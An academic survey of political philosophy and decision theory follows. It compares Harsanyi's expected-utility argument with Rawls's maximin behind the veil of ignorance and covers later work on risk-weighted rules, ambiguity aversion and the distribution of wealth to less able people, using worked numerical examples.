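Harsanyi gives no figures, but suppose dying has a utility of 0, the dull job 40 and the excellent job 100. If the chance of a crash is one in a million, the Chicago job has an expected utility of 99.9999. She should take it unless the chance of a crash is above 60%. Maximin compares only the worst results, 40 in New York and 0 in Chicago, so it favors New York however safe the flight is. By the same reasoning, she could never cross a street. Harsanyi concludes that maximin is irrational because it makes a choice depend entirely on a very unlikely event.

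Rawls had already agreed in 1974 that maximin is irrational when people know the probabilities. The traveller can find out how often planes crash, and she cares a great deal about the difference between the two jobs, so her choice does not meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin.

Harsanyi's better argument against those conditions themselves is that maximin gives sensible advice only when maximising expected utility would give the same advice, or something nearly as good. Suppose the guaranteed minimum has a utility of 95, the best life 100 and an intolerable life 0. A gamble between the best life and the intolerable one beats the guarantee only if the chance of the intolerable life is below 5%. Someone who maximises expected utility would therefore refuse most such gambles too.

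Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* describes what follows if we take the conditions literally. The parties would want a fixed quantity of primary goods, as a climber wants one pair of nailed boots, because less would be useless and more would be pointless. They would then choose the guarantee whatever the probabilities were, without needing maximin as a rule. But if they care even a little about having more, a small enough risk of disaster could be worth taking, so the probabilities matter again and Rawls has to explain why the parties should ignore them.

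Harsanyi also imagines a doctor with enough antibiotic to treat only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer if treated. Harsanyi thinks the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, which he considers absurd. Rawls can reply that his principle applies to a society's main institutions, not to each decision made within them. This reply works for a single doctor's decision but is less convincing for the rules of a national health service.

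### Is an equal chance a neutral assumption?

Rawls concedes that if the parties used probabilities at all, equal ones would be reasonable, but he objects to using any probabilities without evidence for them. He also says that a party could more easily justify a cautious choice to her descendants. Harsanyi thinks a cautious choice would be harder to justify, because every descendant except the worst off could complain that their ancestor had given one position too much weight.

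Harsanyi argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between getting $100 if a candidate wins an election and getting $100 if she loses. If you bet on her winning, you act as if her chance of winning is at least one half, and if you bet on her losing, you act as if it is at most one half. He says that a person who follows maximin likewise acts as if the worst possibility were certain, or nearly so.

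This can't be right if the possibilities are identities. Suppose that three societies give Bob and Andrea the following levels of welfare:

| Society | Bob | Andrea |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 9 |
| Second | 9 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 2 |

Maximin selects the third society, but a chooser who maximises expected welfare would not, whatever her probability of being Bob. The expected welfares of the first two societies always add up to 10, so at least one of them offers 5 or more, which is more than the third offers. She would prefer the third only if she were sure of being Bob in the first society and Andrea in the second. Maximin therefore isn't the same as maximising expected welfare with a pessimistic guess about who she will be.

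Harsanyi can reply that this makes maximin even less rational, because it violates the axioms of Bayesian decision theory. But his argument then depends on accepting those axioms behind the veil, and even if we accept them, they do not require the probabilities to be equal.

To get equal probabilities, Harsanyi needs the principle of insufficient reason, Laplace's rule for cases of ignorance. Gustafsson notes that this principle works only if we have a privileged way to divide up the possibilities. Suppose a society has 90 workers and 10 owners, and one scheme gives each worker 4 and each owner 14, while another gives everyone 6. If a party has an equal chance of being each person, the first scheme has an expected value of 5, so she prefers the second. If she instead has an equal chance of belonging to each class, the first scheme has an expected value of 9, so she prefers the first.

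Counting by persons is the obvious choice if we already think that each person should matter equally, and Harsanyi allows in a footnote that the equal chance can express this moral principle. Equal probabilities are an added assumption, though an attractive one, because ignorance alone gives the parties no reason to count persons instead of classes. Rawls's parties also do not know how many workers and owners their society has, so they would need further assumptions to work out their chance of being either.

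Maximin avoids this problem, because the worst result is the same however we divide the possibilities. But leaving out probabilities is not neutral either, because a party who ignores them cannot give more weight to a benefit when more people receive it. This prevents large gains for many people from outweighing losses for a few, as Rawls wants, but it does so even when those losses are trivial.

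### Rejecting the difference principle without equal chances

Gustafsson argues that the parties would reject the difference principle even if they had no idea how likely they were to be any particular person. He assumes only that they can consider ordinary risks people would face after the veil lifts, such as the risk that an industry will fail. For simplicity, his numbers represent well-being, but they could equally represent shares of primary goods.

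In his first case, one set of institutions gives either Alice 5 and Bob 1 or Alice 1 and Bob 5, with equal probability. Another set gives each of them 2 for certain. Applied to final results, the difference principle favours the certain 2, because someone always ends up with 1 under the alternative. But the risky institutions give Alice and Bob an expected 3 each. A party can therefore see that she has better prospects under the risky institutions whether she is Alice or Bob, without knowing how likely she is to be either.

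A Rawlsian might say that the parties should ignore every probability, including those of ordinary risks. Gustafsson thinks this misreads Rawls, who objects only to probabilities that have no basis in particular facts. Ignoring every probability also has bad results. Suppose that one set of institutions has a 99% chance of giving Alice and Bob 101 each and a 1% chance of giving them 1 each, while a second set gives Alice 2 and Bob 3 for certain. Parties who considered only the worst possible result would choose the second set, which is unequal and very probably much worse for both.

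Rawls himself says that the difference principle concerns people's expectations. On this version we look for the person with the lowest expected well-being and make that as high as possible, which gives the right answer in both cases. Gustafsson's remaining case adds a chance to change course:

1. Society first chooses between safe institutions that give Alice and Bob 4 each and risky ones.
2. If it chooses the risky ones, a chance event with even odds decides whether Alice is set to get 9 and Bob 1, or the reverse.
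3. Society can then let that result stand or switch to institutions that give each of them 3.

At the start, the risky institutions look best because each person can expect 5 on average. But once the result is known, one person expects only 1, so the difference principle requires the switch, and everyone ends up with 3. If society foresees this, it chooses the safe institutions at the start, and everyone gets 4. Both results are worse for Alice and Bob than the 5 each could expect if society chose the risky institutions and kept them.

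The difference principle could tell society to stick to whichever plan was best at some starting point, but that point would have to be specified. Gustafsson considers the founding of society, which has no exact date and means little to people born centuries later. He also considers a separate starting point for each generation, but generations overlap and could get conflicting instructions. Rawls also requires that people be able to enter the original position at any time and choose the same principles.

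Gustafsson's argument works even if the parties are averse to risk, because he can change the numbers so that the safe option is only slightly better than the gamble's worse outcome. Most people who are cautious would still prefer an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000 to a certain $1,001. Only an extreme aversion to risk would block the argument, and Rawls does not attribute one to the parties.

A Rawlsian could instead deny that the parties should reject a principle because it does badly in one possible case. They are choosing a simple public rule for their society's institutions, and the alternatives may do worse elsewhere. Gustafsson compares the difference principle with any principle that does better in his cases, including a copy of it with an exception for those cases. Rawls could say that such a copy is not on the short list from which the parties choose. He also warned that every theory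 is probably wrong somewhere, and that a counterexample may show only that. I think this reply works better against the case with a change of course than against the first case, where the difference principle applied to final results gives up a better prospect for everyone.

The problem with changing course also arises outside Rawls's theory. An observer who wants to toss a coin for the kidney machine, because a coin is fair to both patients, has the same reason to toss again once Andrea has won. The utilitarian rule avoids the problem because it gives no weight to the fairness of the coin. In Gustafsson's case, a utilitarian would let the result stand, since 9 and 1 add up to more than 3 and 3.

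### Could a utilitarian society be better for everyone?

Rawls's parties know economics, so they can also consider how each principle would affect an economy. If every group were better off under utilitarian institutions than under Rawlsian ones, the parties could choose the utilitarian rule without any view about probability or risk.

By definition, no society can give the worst-off group more primary goods than one that follows the difference principle. A utilitarian society can at most match it on primary goods, or do better for that group on something else, such as well-being.

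Suppose skilled people earn β units of income for each unit of time they work, and unskilled people earn one. The government taxes only the skilled, at a rate *t*, and gives the money to the unskilled. Everyone's well-being is their free time plus the square root of their income, and they choose their own hours. A skilled person then works for β(1 − *t*)/4 units. An unskilled person works only until her income reaches 1/4, because beyond that point another unit of income adds less to her well-being than the free time she would give up to earn it.

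The table compares the utilitarian tax rate with one that the difference principle allows. It sets zero well-being at the level of someone who never works and has no income.

| Wage ratio β | Rule | Tax rate | Skilled income | Unskilled income | Skilled well-being | Unskilled well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Utilitarian | 25% | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Difference principle | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
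| 4 | Utilitarian | 28% | 2.09 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| 4 | Difference principle | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When β is 2, the unskilled have the same income under both rules, and the skilled have more than twice as much under the utilitarian one. But the difference principle permits any tax rate up to 50%, because the unskilled work less as the transfer grows and so have the same income at each of these rates. The table uses 50% for the Rawlsian society because that rate gives the unskilled the most free time.

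A Rawlsian can deny that this is the right way to break the tie. If only income matters, a version of the difference principle that breaks ties in favour of the next-worst-off group would choose no tax, which is best for the skilled. Rawls later suggested that free time might also count as a primary good. If it does, the unskilled are better off with the 50% tax.

If hours of work can't be negative, as the table requires, the unskilled are worse off under the utilitarian rule at a wage ratio of 4 and at every higher ratio. Without that requirement, the algebra gives both groups more well-being under the utilitarian rule whenever β is above 3, but it has the unskilled working negative hours. At a ratio of 4, for example, it gives a utilitarian tax of 37.5% and a transfer of about 0.94, so an unskilled person could get back down to an income of 0.25 only by buying more free time than exists.

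A different economy might still give the worst-off group more well-being under a utilitarian tax. A Rawlsian would be tempted to adopt the same tax and call it an application of the difference principle. Rawls's demand for publicity makes that awkward, because he identifies a society's conception of justice by what it openly affirms. He says that if a society publicly committed to his principles happened to have the highest average utility, the parties would still have chosen his principles and not the utilitarian one. A utilitarian can say the same about a society that openly maximises utility and happens to be best for the worst off. The Rawlsian would then have to insist that the parties compare shares of primary goods, even when they know everyone would live better under the other rule.

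## Which rules follow from other attitudes to risk and ignorance?

Harsanyi's observer averages over all the positions it might occupy, while a party who uses maximin looks only at the worst one. A deliberator could also fall between these two, caring more about the worse positions without ignoring the better ones. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) derives a rule for such a deliberator from risk-weighted expected utility, her own theory of rational choice.

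### Giving less weight to the chance of doing better

Buchak treats a gamble as a guaranteed minimum plus a series of possible improvements. Suppose someone can keep a dull job with a utility of 4 or join a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of leaving her with 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. If she joins, she is sure of at least 1, and she has an 80% chance of getting 3 more, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of a further 1. Multiplying each improvement by its chance and adding the results to the minimum gives the ordinary expected utility, 1 + 2.4 + 0.6 + 0.01 = 4.01, which slightly favours the start-up.

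Buchak lets her multiply each improvement by *r*(*p*) instead, where *p* is the chance of getting it. The risk function *r* expresses how much a benefit matters to her when she has only a chance of it. A certain benefit gets full weight, an impossible one gets none, and a more likely benefit never gets less weight than a less likely one. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², the three improvements get weights of 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001. The start-up then scores only 3.10, so she keeps her dull job.

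Buchak changes how utilities are combined, while an observer who takes the square root of welfare changes the utilities themselves. She argues that we can know how good and how likely each possible result is without knowing how to combine them into a single value. Averaging is one way, and she sees no reason to consider it the only rational one.

Buchak keeps Harsanyi's assumption that deliberators behind the veil have an equal chance of being each person, and also assumes that they agree about how well off each person is. A deliberator with an equal chance of being Bob or Andrea then values an outcome at the worse-off person's level plus *r*(1/2) times the gap between the two people's levels. The table applies this formula to the three outcomes from the first section. The figures were calculated for this report and do not come from Buchak.

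| Risk function | *r*(1/2) | A (1, 9) | B (4, 4) | C (3, 6) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | A |
| *p*^1.5 | 0.35 | 3.83 | 4 | 4.06 | C |
| *p*² | 0.25 | 3 | 4 | 3.75 | B |
| Maximin | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 | B |

A scores highest when *r*(1/2) is above 0.4, B when it is below one third, and C in between. Cautious attitudes lead to rules that range from the average to maximin. Attraction to risk leads to rules outside this range. With *r*(*p*) = √*p*, for example, A scores 6.66, more than its average.

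Buchak calls the cautious rules "relative prioritarianism", because the weight a person gets depends on her rank and not on her absolute level of welfare. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel 2020) gives an example of how this differs from ordinary prioritarianism. Two people can have 32 units of welfare each, or one can have 16 and the other 64. Two further people are unaffected. If *r*(*p*) = *p*² and the unaffected pair have 32 each, the equal split scores better, by 32 to 27. If they have 80 each, the unequal split scores better, by 47 to 44, because the person with 64 is no longer at the top and her gain counts for more. A prioritarian who adds up square roots would prefer the unequal split in both cases, because the unaffected pair add the same amount to the total under either split.

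### How cautious should a deliberator be?

Many risk functions are rational on Buchak's theory, so she needs a way to pick one. She starts by separating attitudes that are merely consistent from those that are also reasonable. Someone who never leaves home because she might have a car accident could be consistent, but we would still think she gives too much weight to the worst case.

Buchak then asks how we should take risks for someone else. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and you can't tell whether he has a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would relieve a spasm but cause intense pain if the muscle is pulled. Ice wouldn't help a spasm, so he would stay in moderate pain, but it would reduce the pain of a pulled muscle to mild. If the two injuries are equally likely, Buchak thinks you could reasonably choose either treatment for yourself but should choose ice for him, because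 you don't know whether he would accept the risk of heat.

She adds that you should choose heat if a pulled muscle is unlikely enough. For illustration, suppose relief has a utility of 10, mild pain 6, moderate pain 4 and intense pain 0. At even odds, both treatments have an expected utility of 5. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², heat scores 2.5 and ice scores 4.5. Heat becomes better once the chance of a pulled muscle falls below about 35%. So a cautious person can still take risks that maximin would always forbid.

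Buchak derives her Risk Principle from cases like this. Under it, when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we know, we should use that attitude, and when we don't know it, we should use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. The principle doesn't extend to tastes. If you are buying ice cream for someone and don't know whether he prefers chocolate or vanilla, neither flavour is the safe default, and learning that most people like chocolate gives you a reason to buy it. But learning that most people would accept the heat treatment doesn't give you a good enough reason to use it on a patient whose attitude you don't know if a sizable minority would refuse.

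All of Buchak's deliberators adopt this default attitude, whatever their own, so they agree on a rule. She defends the default by considering what we would have to say to the person afterwards. If he ends up in intense pain, "the ice might not have helped" is a poor answer. If he ends up in moderate pain, we can more easily explain that heat might have made things much worse. She rejects neutrality because bad results need a stronger justification. But he could also ask why he missed out on relief, and maximin gives no weight to that complaint.

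Buchak extends this reasoning to societies. Anyone who would have done better under another policy can ask for a justification, and we owe a stronger one to people who are worse off. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and two people, the better-off person must gain more than three points for each point the worse-off person loses. The better off can also complain if we ask them to give up 2,000 units so that the worse off gain 10.

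This may help explain a puzzle about how people judge health policies. Buchak cites a study by Eric Nord in which people counted the interests of the worst off about five times as much as those of the best off, although most were much less cautious about risks to their own health. On her account, these attitudes are consistent, because people may take whatever reasonable risks they like with their own lives, but a social policy should follow the default. She calls the data only suggestive, partly because the experimenters assumed their subjects maximised expected utility.

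Buchak also thinks that the gap between personal risks and social policy answers Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, replies that Buchak's rule still lets large enough gains for the better off make up for losses to the worse off, which is what Rawls was complaining about. This seems right, although Rawls's complaint then counts against every rule in this range except maximin. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, rejects an earlier step in Buchak's argument, her version of the equal-chance assumption. He also argues that her rule fails for the question about distribution that Rawls was asking.

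### Policies with uncertain results

Buchak considers only policies whose results are certain. Nebel asks what Buchak's deliberator should do when the results are uncertain. In the table below, two states of the world are equally likely, and Cat and Dan both have the risk attitude *r*(*p*) = *p*². The numbers are Nebel's, with new labels.

| Policy | State 1 (Cat, Dan) | State 2 (Cat, Dan) | Rank-weighted value in each state | Value of each person's prospect | Value behind the veil |
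|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |
| Q | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
| R | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |

The deliberator does not know who she is or which state will occur, so she faces four equally likely possibilities, such as being Dan in state 2. When she applies her risk function to all four together, she chooses P. But by Buchak's rule, Q has a better distribution than P in both states. Cat and Dan, who know who they are, would both prefer R to P.

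This happens because the deliberator considers only the list of four welfare levels. P contains 52 twice and 24 twice, and it makes no difference to her which of these occur in the same society or belong to the same person. Q and R contain the same four levels as each other, so she is indifferent between them too.

We could extend Buchak's rule in two other ways. One is to work out how good the distribution is in each state and then apply the risk function to those values. Nebel shows that this sometimes selects a policy that gives everyone a worse prospect than an alternative would. The other is to work out how good each person's prospect is and then weight people by rank. This can select a policy with a worse distribution in every state than an alternative. A society that used this second method might refuse to find out which state would occur, even if finding out would bring everyone a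 small benefit.

The utilitarian rule avoids this problem because the order of the steps doesn't affect an average, but many egalitarian rules face it. Nebel proves that if a rule makes the importance of helping some people depend on how others are doing, following it will sometimes make it impossible both to respect what everyone prefers and to choose the policy that turns out better in every state. A supporter of Buchak could give up one of these principles, but Nebel points out that overriding a unanimous preference fits badly with Buchak's promise to justify policies to each person.

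Nebel's argument is a stronger objection to Buchak's use of the veil than to her rule, because the veil leads to the method that breaks both principles. Someone who weights people by rank for other reasons can choose one of the two-step methods and break only one principle.

### Deliberators who have no probabilities

Buchak changes how deliberators respond to known chances. Gajdos and Kandil (2008), in *The ignorant observer*, remove those chances, as Rawls did, but do not assume that the observer will then use maximin.

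They represent complete ignorance by the set of all possible probabilities, so the observer's chance of being Bob could be anything from 0 to 1. The observer narrows this range towards one half, then values each outcome using the probability in the narrowed range that is worst for that outcome. How far the observer narrows the range depends on how much he or she dislikes uncertainty. If the narrowed range is 0.4 to 0.6, the worst case for outcome A is a 0.6 chance of being Bob, which gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.2.

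Gajdos and Kandil prove that, under their axioms, this is the same as mixing the minimum with the average. If the minimum has weight α, the value of an outcome is α times the lowest welfare plus (1 − α) times the average. When α = 0 we have Harsanyi's rule, and when α = 1 we have maximin. By arithmetic on our example, the three outcomes score as follows:

- A scores 5 − 4α.
- B scores 4.
- C scores 4.5 − 1.5α.

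A therefore wins when α is below 0.2, C wins between 0.2 and one third, and B wins above one third.

With two people, these rules are equivalent to Buchak's, since a weight of α has the same effect as setting *r*(1/2) to (1 − α)/2. With more people, the two families can rank distributions differently. Suppose one person has 0 whatever happens, and the other two can have either 1 and 0 or one half each. The minimum and the average are the same in both cases, so Gajdos and Kandil's observer is indifferent. Buchak's deliberator with *r*(*p*) = *p*² prefers the even split, which scores 0.22, to the uneven one, which scores 0.11. Gajdos and Kandil admit that ignoring inequality among everyone except the worst off is a weakness of their rule.

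They still recommend a weight between 0 and 1. An observer with α = 1 would be at least as willing to be the worst-off person for certain as to face complete ignorance, which they find very implausible. An observer with α = 0 doesn't care whether two people get 1 and 0 or one half each, and so faces Diamond's objection about fairness. These are good reasons to avoid the extremes, but we can't use them to choose between α = 0.1 and α = 0.9, and the choice between A and B in our example depends on which we use.

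The mixed rule also needs a common scale for welfare. Gajdos and Kandil get one by assuming that everyone's utility has the same lowest and highest possible values. They acknowledge that someone with a disability might seem unable to reach the same level as others, and suggest that the possible societies could include one in which that person is not disabled. The shared limits make people's utilities comparable, but Gajdos and Kandil do not claim that these utilities measure welfare in the utilitarian's sense.

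### Dislike of unknown probabilities

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, considers deliberators who have some idea of their chances but are not sure of them. Suppose you know from a long record of tosses that one coin is fair, while a second coin has either two heads or two tails, and you don't know which. Many people would pay more to bet on the first coin, even though heads might seem 50% likely for both. Economists call this preference for known chances ambiguity aversion.

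Stefánsson argues that ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown probabilities, is a reasonable form of risk aversion. Buchak says that deliberators should be as cautious as is reasonable. If both are right, deliberators should be averse to unknown probabilities as well as to known risks.

Suppose a deliberator thinks her chance of being Bob is equally likely to be 1/4 or 3/4. Outcome A then has an expected welfare of 7 or 3, C has 5.25 or 3.75, and B has 4 either way. If she averages the two possibilities, A ranks highest, with 5, as it does for Harsanyi. If she gives the less favourable possibility three times the weight of the other, C ranks highest, with 4.125, while A and B both score 4. The three-to-one weighting is an illustration, not Stefánsson's formula.

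Stefánsson derives a rule called Distribution-Sensitive Utilitarianism, which he classifies as a form of egalitarianism despite its name. Unlike the utilitarian and prioritarian rules, it evaluates the distribution as a whole, so we generally can't break its verdict down into a separate score for each person. He concludes that the veil supports neither utilitarianism nor prioritarianism unless we assume that deliberators are indifferent to ambiguity.

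Because Buchak uses equal chances to express equal treatment, not ignorance, she could reply that her deliberator has no reason to wonder whether the real chance of being Bob is 3/4. Stefánsson's argument therefore works best against people who think the equal chance describes what a deliberator should believe.

### Does the veil choose the rule?

In all these models, the rule depends on the deliberator's attitude to risk or uncertainty. A neutral deliberator chooses the average, an extremely cautious one chooses maximin, and a moderately cautious one chooses a rule between these two. Buchak says her argument can be used to derive different rules from different attitudes. If we used the attitude typical in our society, she thinks we would give extra weight to the very worst off and the very best off, because people tend to overweight small chances of both good and bad results.

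Even if we fix the set of attitudes, we have to decide how to combine them. *On Measuring Welfare ‘Behind a Veil of Ignorance’* describes a society with many attitudes to risk, in which the holders of each attitude have a veto. If they can veto accepting an income distribution, the result is maximin. If they can veto rejecting it, the result is the geometric mean, which for two people is the square root of the product of their incomes. If the numbers in our example are incomes, B is best under maximin and C is best under the geometric mean.

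The theory of rational choice does not settle which rule people would choose behind the veil. Maskin, in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, shows that different axioms for choice under complete ignorance lead to equal probabilities, to a version of maximin, or to maximax, which considers only the best possible result. Davidson (2024), in *Cultural theory and political philosophy*, suggests that people's dispositions towards uncertain risks inevitably shape their theories of justice. If this hypothesis is right, it would help explain why philosophers who agree about the veil still disagree about what people would choose behind it.

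Gajdos and Kandil accept that impartiality cannot settle the choice between Harsanyi and Rawls. They treat what the observer should know as a moral question, and how to choose with that knowledge as a question of rationality. This division is sensible, but their theorem allows rational observers to have any α from 0 to 1. If α is just a fact about the observer's temperament, it is hard to see why it should determine how a society treats its worst-off members.

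Buchak has a better answer. She agrees that she puts a moral assumption into the procedure, but says the conclusion is substantially different. The assumption is about how to treat one stranger whose preferences we don't know, while the conclusion is about how to weigh many people's interests. Someone could be confident that we should put ice on the stranger's shoulder but have no idea how a society should divide its wealth, and that person would learn something from the argument.

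A utilitarian is less likely to be persuaded. With the utilities used above, he thinks heat and ice are equally good at even odds, and he can say that our preference for ice comes from a fear of being blamed. Buchak replies that a bad result needs more justification than a good one. But this is close to the view that the worse off have a stronger claim, applied to one person's possible futures instead of to different people. If he rejects it in the shoulder case, the veil gives him no separate reason to accept it for society.

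## What if some people get less welfare from the same resources?

The rules compared so far start from how well each person fares. But governments mostly hand out money, medical care and other resources, and the same amount can do more for one person than for another. Roemer (2001), in *Egalitarianism against the Veil of Ignorance*, used this fact to challenge Harsanyi's belief that his rule was not too inegalitarian. Roemer argued that once we fill a gap in Harsanyi's argument, the observer moves resources from disabled people to able ones.

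Moreno-Ternero and Roemer count a rule as giving priority to the less able if people who need more wealth to reach the same welfare get at least as much wealth as others. Even an equal split of the money passes this test, but Harsanyi's observer can fail it.

### What neutrality adds

Harsanyi's principle of acceptance left the weights on Andrea's and Bob's utilities undetermined. To set them, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer (2008), in *The Veil of Ignorance Violates Priority*, give the observer a complete ranking of positions by welfare, which they treat as a fact about how people experience their lives. They introduce the concept of "objective empathy" to make these comparisons. They then add the principle of neutrality, under which the observer prefers one position to another exactly when the person in it is better off. The observer therefore can't prefer to be Andrea because of her sex, race,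 nationality, religion or politics.

Neutrality also settles disputes like the one between Mongin's banker and shoemaker, because it requires every observer to prefer being the shoemaker if the shoemaker is in fact better off.

To see how this fixes the weights, suppose Andrea reaches a low, a middle and a high level of welfare with $0, $25 and $100. Bob needs twice as much, so he reaches these levels with $0, $50 and $200. Both have Alan's attitude to risk, so each one's utility is proportional to the square root of their wealth. Since √25 is half of √100 and √50 is half of √200, acceptance requires the observer to place each person's middle level halfway between their low and high levels. Neutrality requires the same utility for both people at each level, and we can satisfy it by scoring the levels 0, ½ and 1. The weights are then 1/√100 for Andrea and 1/√200 for Bob, or 0.1 and about 0.07.

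Now suppose Bob is indifferent to risk. A sure $50 is then as good for him as a 25% chance of $200, so acceptance places his middle level a quarter of the way up. Andrea's is still halfway up. Neutrality requires the two levels to be equal, so no set of utilities satisfies both principles.

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer call people "risk isomorphic" if, for any three levels of welfare, everyone finds the middle level as good as the same gamble between the other two. They prove that if people are risk isomorphic, exactly one set of von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences satisfies acceptance and neutrality, and that otherwise none does. The second case matters more in practice, because real people's attitudes to risk will rarely if ever match.

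This theorem corrects a mistake in Roemer's 2002 version of the argument. He claimed that acceptance and neutrality always fix the observer's preferences, but he had unknowingly assumed something that made everyone's attitudes match. His examples still hold because the attitudes in them match.

The impossibility also depends on Harsanyi's requirement that the observer treat a chance of being Bob like any other chance. Grant, Kajii and colleagues drop that requirement, so their observer could put Bob's middle level beside Andrea's by giving him a differently curved function. But many pairs of functions would do this, so we still wouldn't know which division the observer prefers.

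### Dividing one unit of wealth

Suppose we have one unit of wealth to divide, and both people are indifferent to risk. Bob still needs twice as much as Andrea, so by neutrality, being Bob with some amount of wealth is as good as being Andrea with half of it. If Andrea gets *W* and Bob gets 1 − *W*, the observer's expected utility is half of *W* plus half of (1 − *W*)/2, which is ¼ + *W*/4. This is highest when *W* = 1, so Andrea gets everything. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer report that in larger groups, if everyone is indifferent to risk and we can rank people by ability, the most able get all the wealth.

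They add that if people are slightly risk-averse, both get something but Andrea gets more, and that Bob gets more than Andrea only if people are very risk-averse. They give no general formula, but we can extend their example to any constant degree of risk aversion ρ.

Call Andrea's wealth *x* and Bob's *y*. The observer maximises *v*(*x*) + *v*(*y*/2), where *v* is the utility function with risk aversion ρ from the first section. A little more wealth for Andrea adds utility at the rate *x*^(−ρ). For Bob the rate is ½(*y*/2)^(−ρ), where the ½ appears because each unit he gets counts as only half a unit for her. At the best division these rates are equal, since otherwise the observer could do better by moving some wealth from one person to the other:

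*x*^(−ρ) = ½(*y*/2)^(−ρ) = 2^(ρ−1) *y*^(−ρ)

Rearranging gives the ratio of Bob's wealth to Andrea's:

*y*/*x* = 2^((ρ−1)/ρ)

The table shows the resulting divisions. It expresses Bob's welfare as the wealth Andrea would need to be as well off as he is, so we can compare it directly with her wealth.

| Risk aversion ρ | Andrea's wealth | Bob's wealth | Bob's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
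| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Limit as ρ grows | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Because of his condition, Bob gets less welfare from each unit of wealth, which is a reason to give it to Andrea. But he is also worse off than her if they have equal wealth, and a cautious observer cares more about improving a bad position than a good one. At ρ = 1 these two considerations cancel exactly.

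The turning point is ρ = 1 however much Bob needs. If he needs *k* times as much wealth as Andrea, we replace the 2 in the formula with *k*, and the ratio is still 1 when ρ = 1. If he needs ten times as much, he gets 0.76 of the wealth at ρ = 2, up from 0.59 when he needed twice as much. At ρ = 0.5 he gets only 1/11, down from a third. So when ρ is below 1, Bob gets less wealth the worse his condition is.

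The row for ρ = 0.5 also shows that a prioritarian rule can fail to give priority to the less able. On the table's welfare scale, this observer adds up the square roots of people's welfare, like the prioritarian in the first section, but still gives Bob half as much wealth as Andrea.

The result also depends on what kind of need Bob has. Suppose he needs 0.2 units for medicine, which he gets however the rest is divided, and after that gets as much welfare from each unit as Andrea does. An observer who is at all averse to risk then splits the remaining 0.8 equally, so Bob has 0.6 in all, Andrea has 0.4, and they are equally well off. Some disabilities are more like this and require a fixed expense, such as a wheelchair, whereas Roemer's challenge applies to conditions that make every additional unit less useful.

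### When attitudes to risk differ

For people whose attitudes don't match, Moreno-Ternero and Roemer propose a procedure that does without a single set of preferences:

1. The observer adopts Andrea's attitude to risk. It converts Bob's wealth into the amount that would make Andrea equally well off, and finds the division that is best on those terms.
2. It does the same with Bob's attitude, converting Andrea's wealth into the equivalent amount for Bob.
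3. It averages the two divisions.

Suppose Andrea's ρ is 0.5 and Bob's is 2. By the formula above, the first step gives Bob 0.33 and the second gives him 0.59, so he ends up with 0.46. If their attitudes matched, both steps would give the same division, so the procedure gives the same result as the theorem wherever the theorem applies. Like the theorem, it can therefore leave the less able person with less wealth.

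The weak point is the average. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer note that the observer could use any weighted average of the divisions. In this example, Bob gets more of the wealth than Andrea only if his own attitude to risk has more than about 66% of the weight. The theorem doesn't require equal weights, though they seem fair. Neutrality was supposed to remove the arbitrary weights from Harsanyi's argument, but we have to choose weights again once people differ in their attitudes to risk.

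### Would people be cautious enough to protect Bob?

Moreno-Ternero and Roemer are sceptical of defending the veil by claiming that rational people would be highly averse to risk when their lifetime wealth is at stake. They note that people often take risks that could kill them, and they find it unappealing to say that only extremely cautious people are rational.

But in their own example, Bob gets half of the wealth once ρ reaches 1, which seems like ordinary caution. Someone with ρ = 1 finds an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 a year as good as a sure $70,700, which is $4,300 below the average. So the defence is better than Moreno-Ternero and Roemer allow, if it only has to pass their test. Equal welfare would take much more caution. Even at ρ = 10, when someone would take a sure $54,000 instead of the same gamble, Bob ends up slightly worse off than Andrea.

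Buchak's deliberators, who give less weight to the chance of doing better, switch more abruptly. Suppose one of them measures utility on the table's scale, so that her caution comes only from her risk function *r*. If *r*(½) is above one third, she gives Andrea everything. If it is below, she gives Bob two thirds of the wealth, which makes the two equally well off. A deliberator with *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5 is cautious by Buchak's definition but would still leave Bob with nothing.

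Even if most people are cautious enough, this is an odd way to protect Bob, because he would get less in a society of bold people than in a society of timid ones, although his illness and needs were the same. Buchak's default attitude avoids some of this problem, but it rests on a moral assumption, so Bob's protection would not come from prudence alone.

### Does it matter why Bob needs more?

Bob might need twice as much wealth because he has expensive tastes. If he had cultivated a love of champagne, we might hold him responsible and not mind that he ends up with less welfare. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer accept this, but say their question is about people who get less welfare from wealth through no fault of their own.

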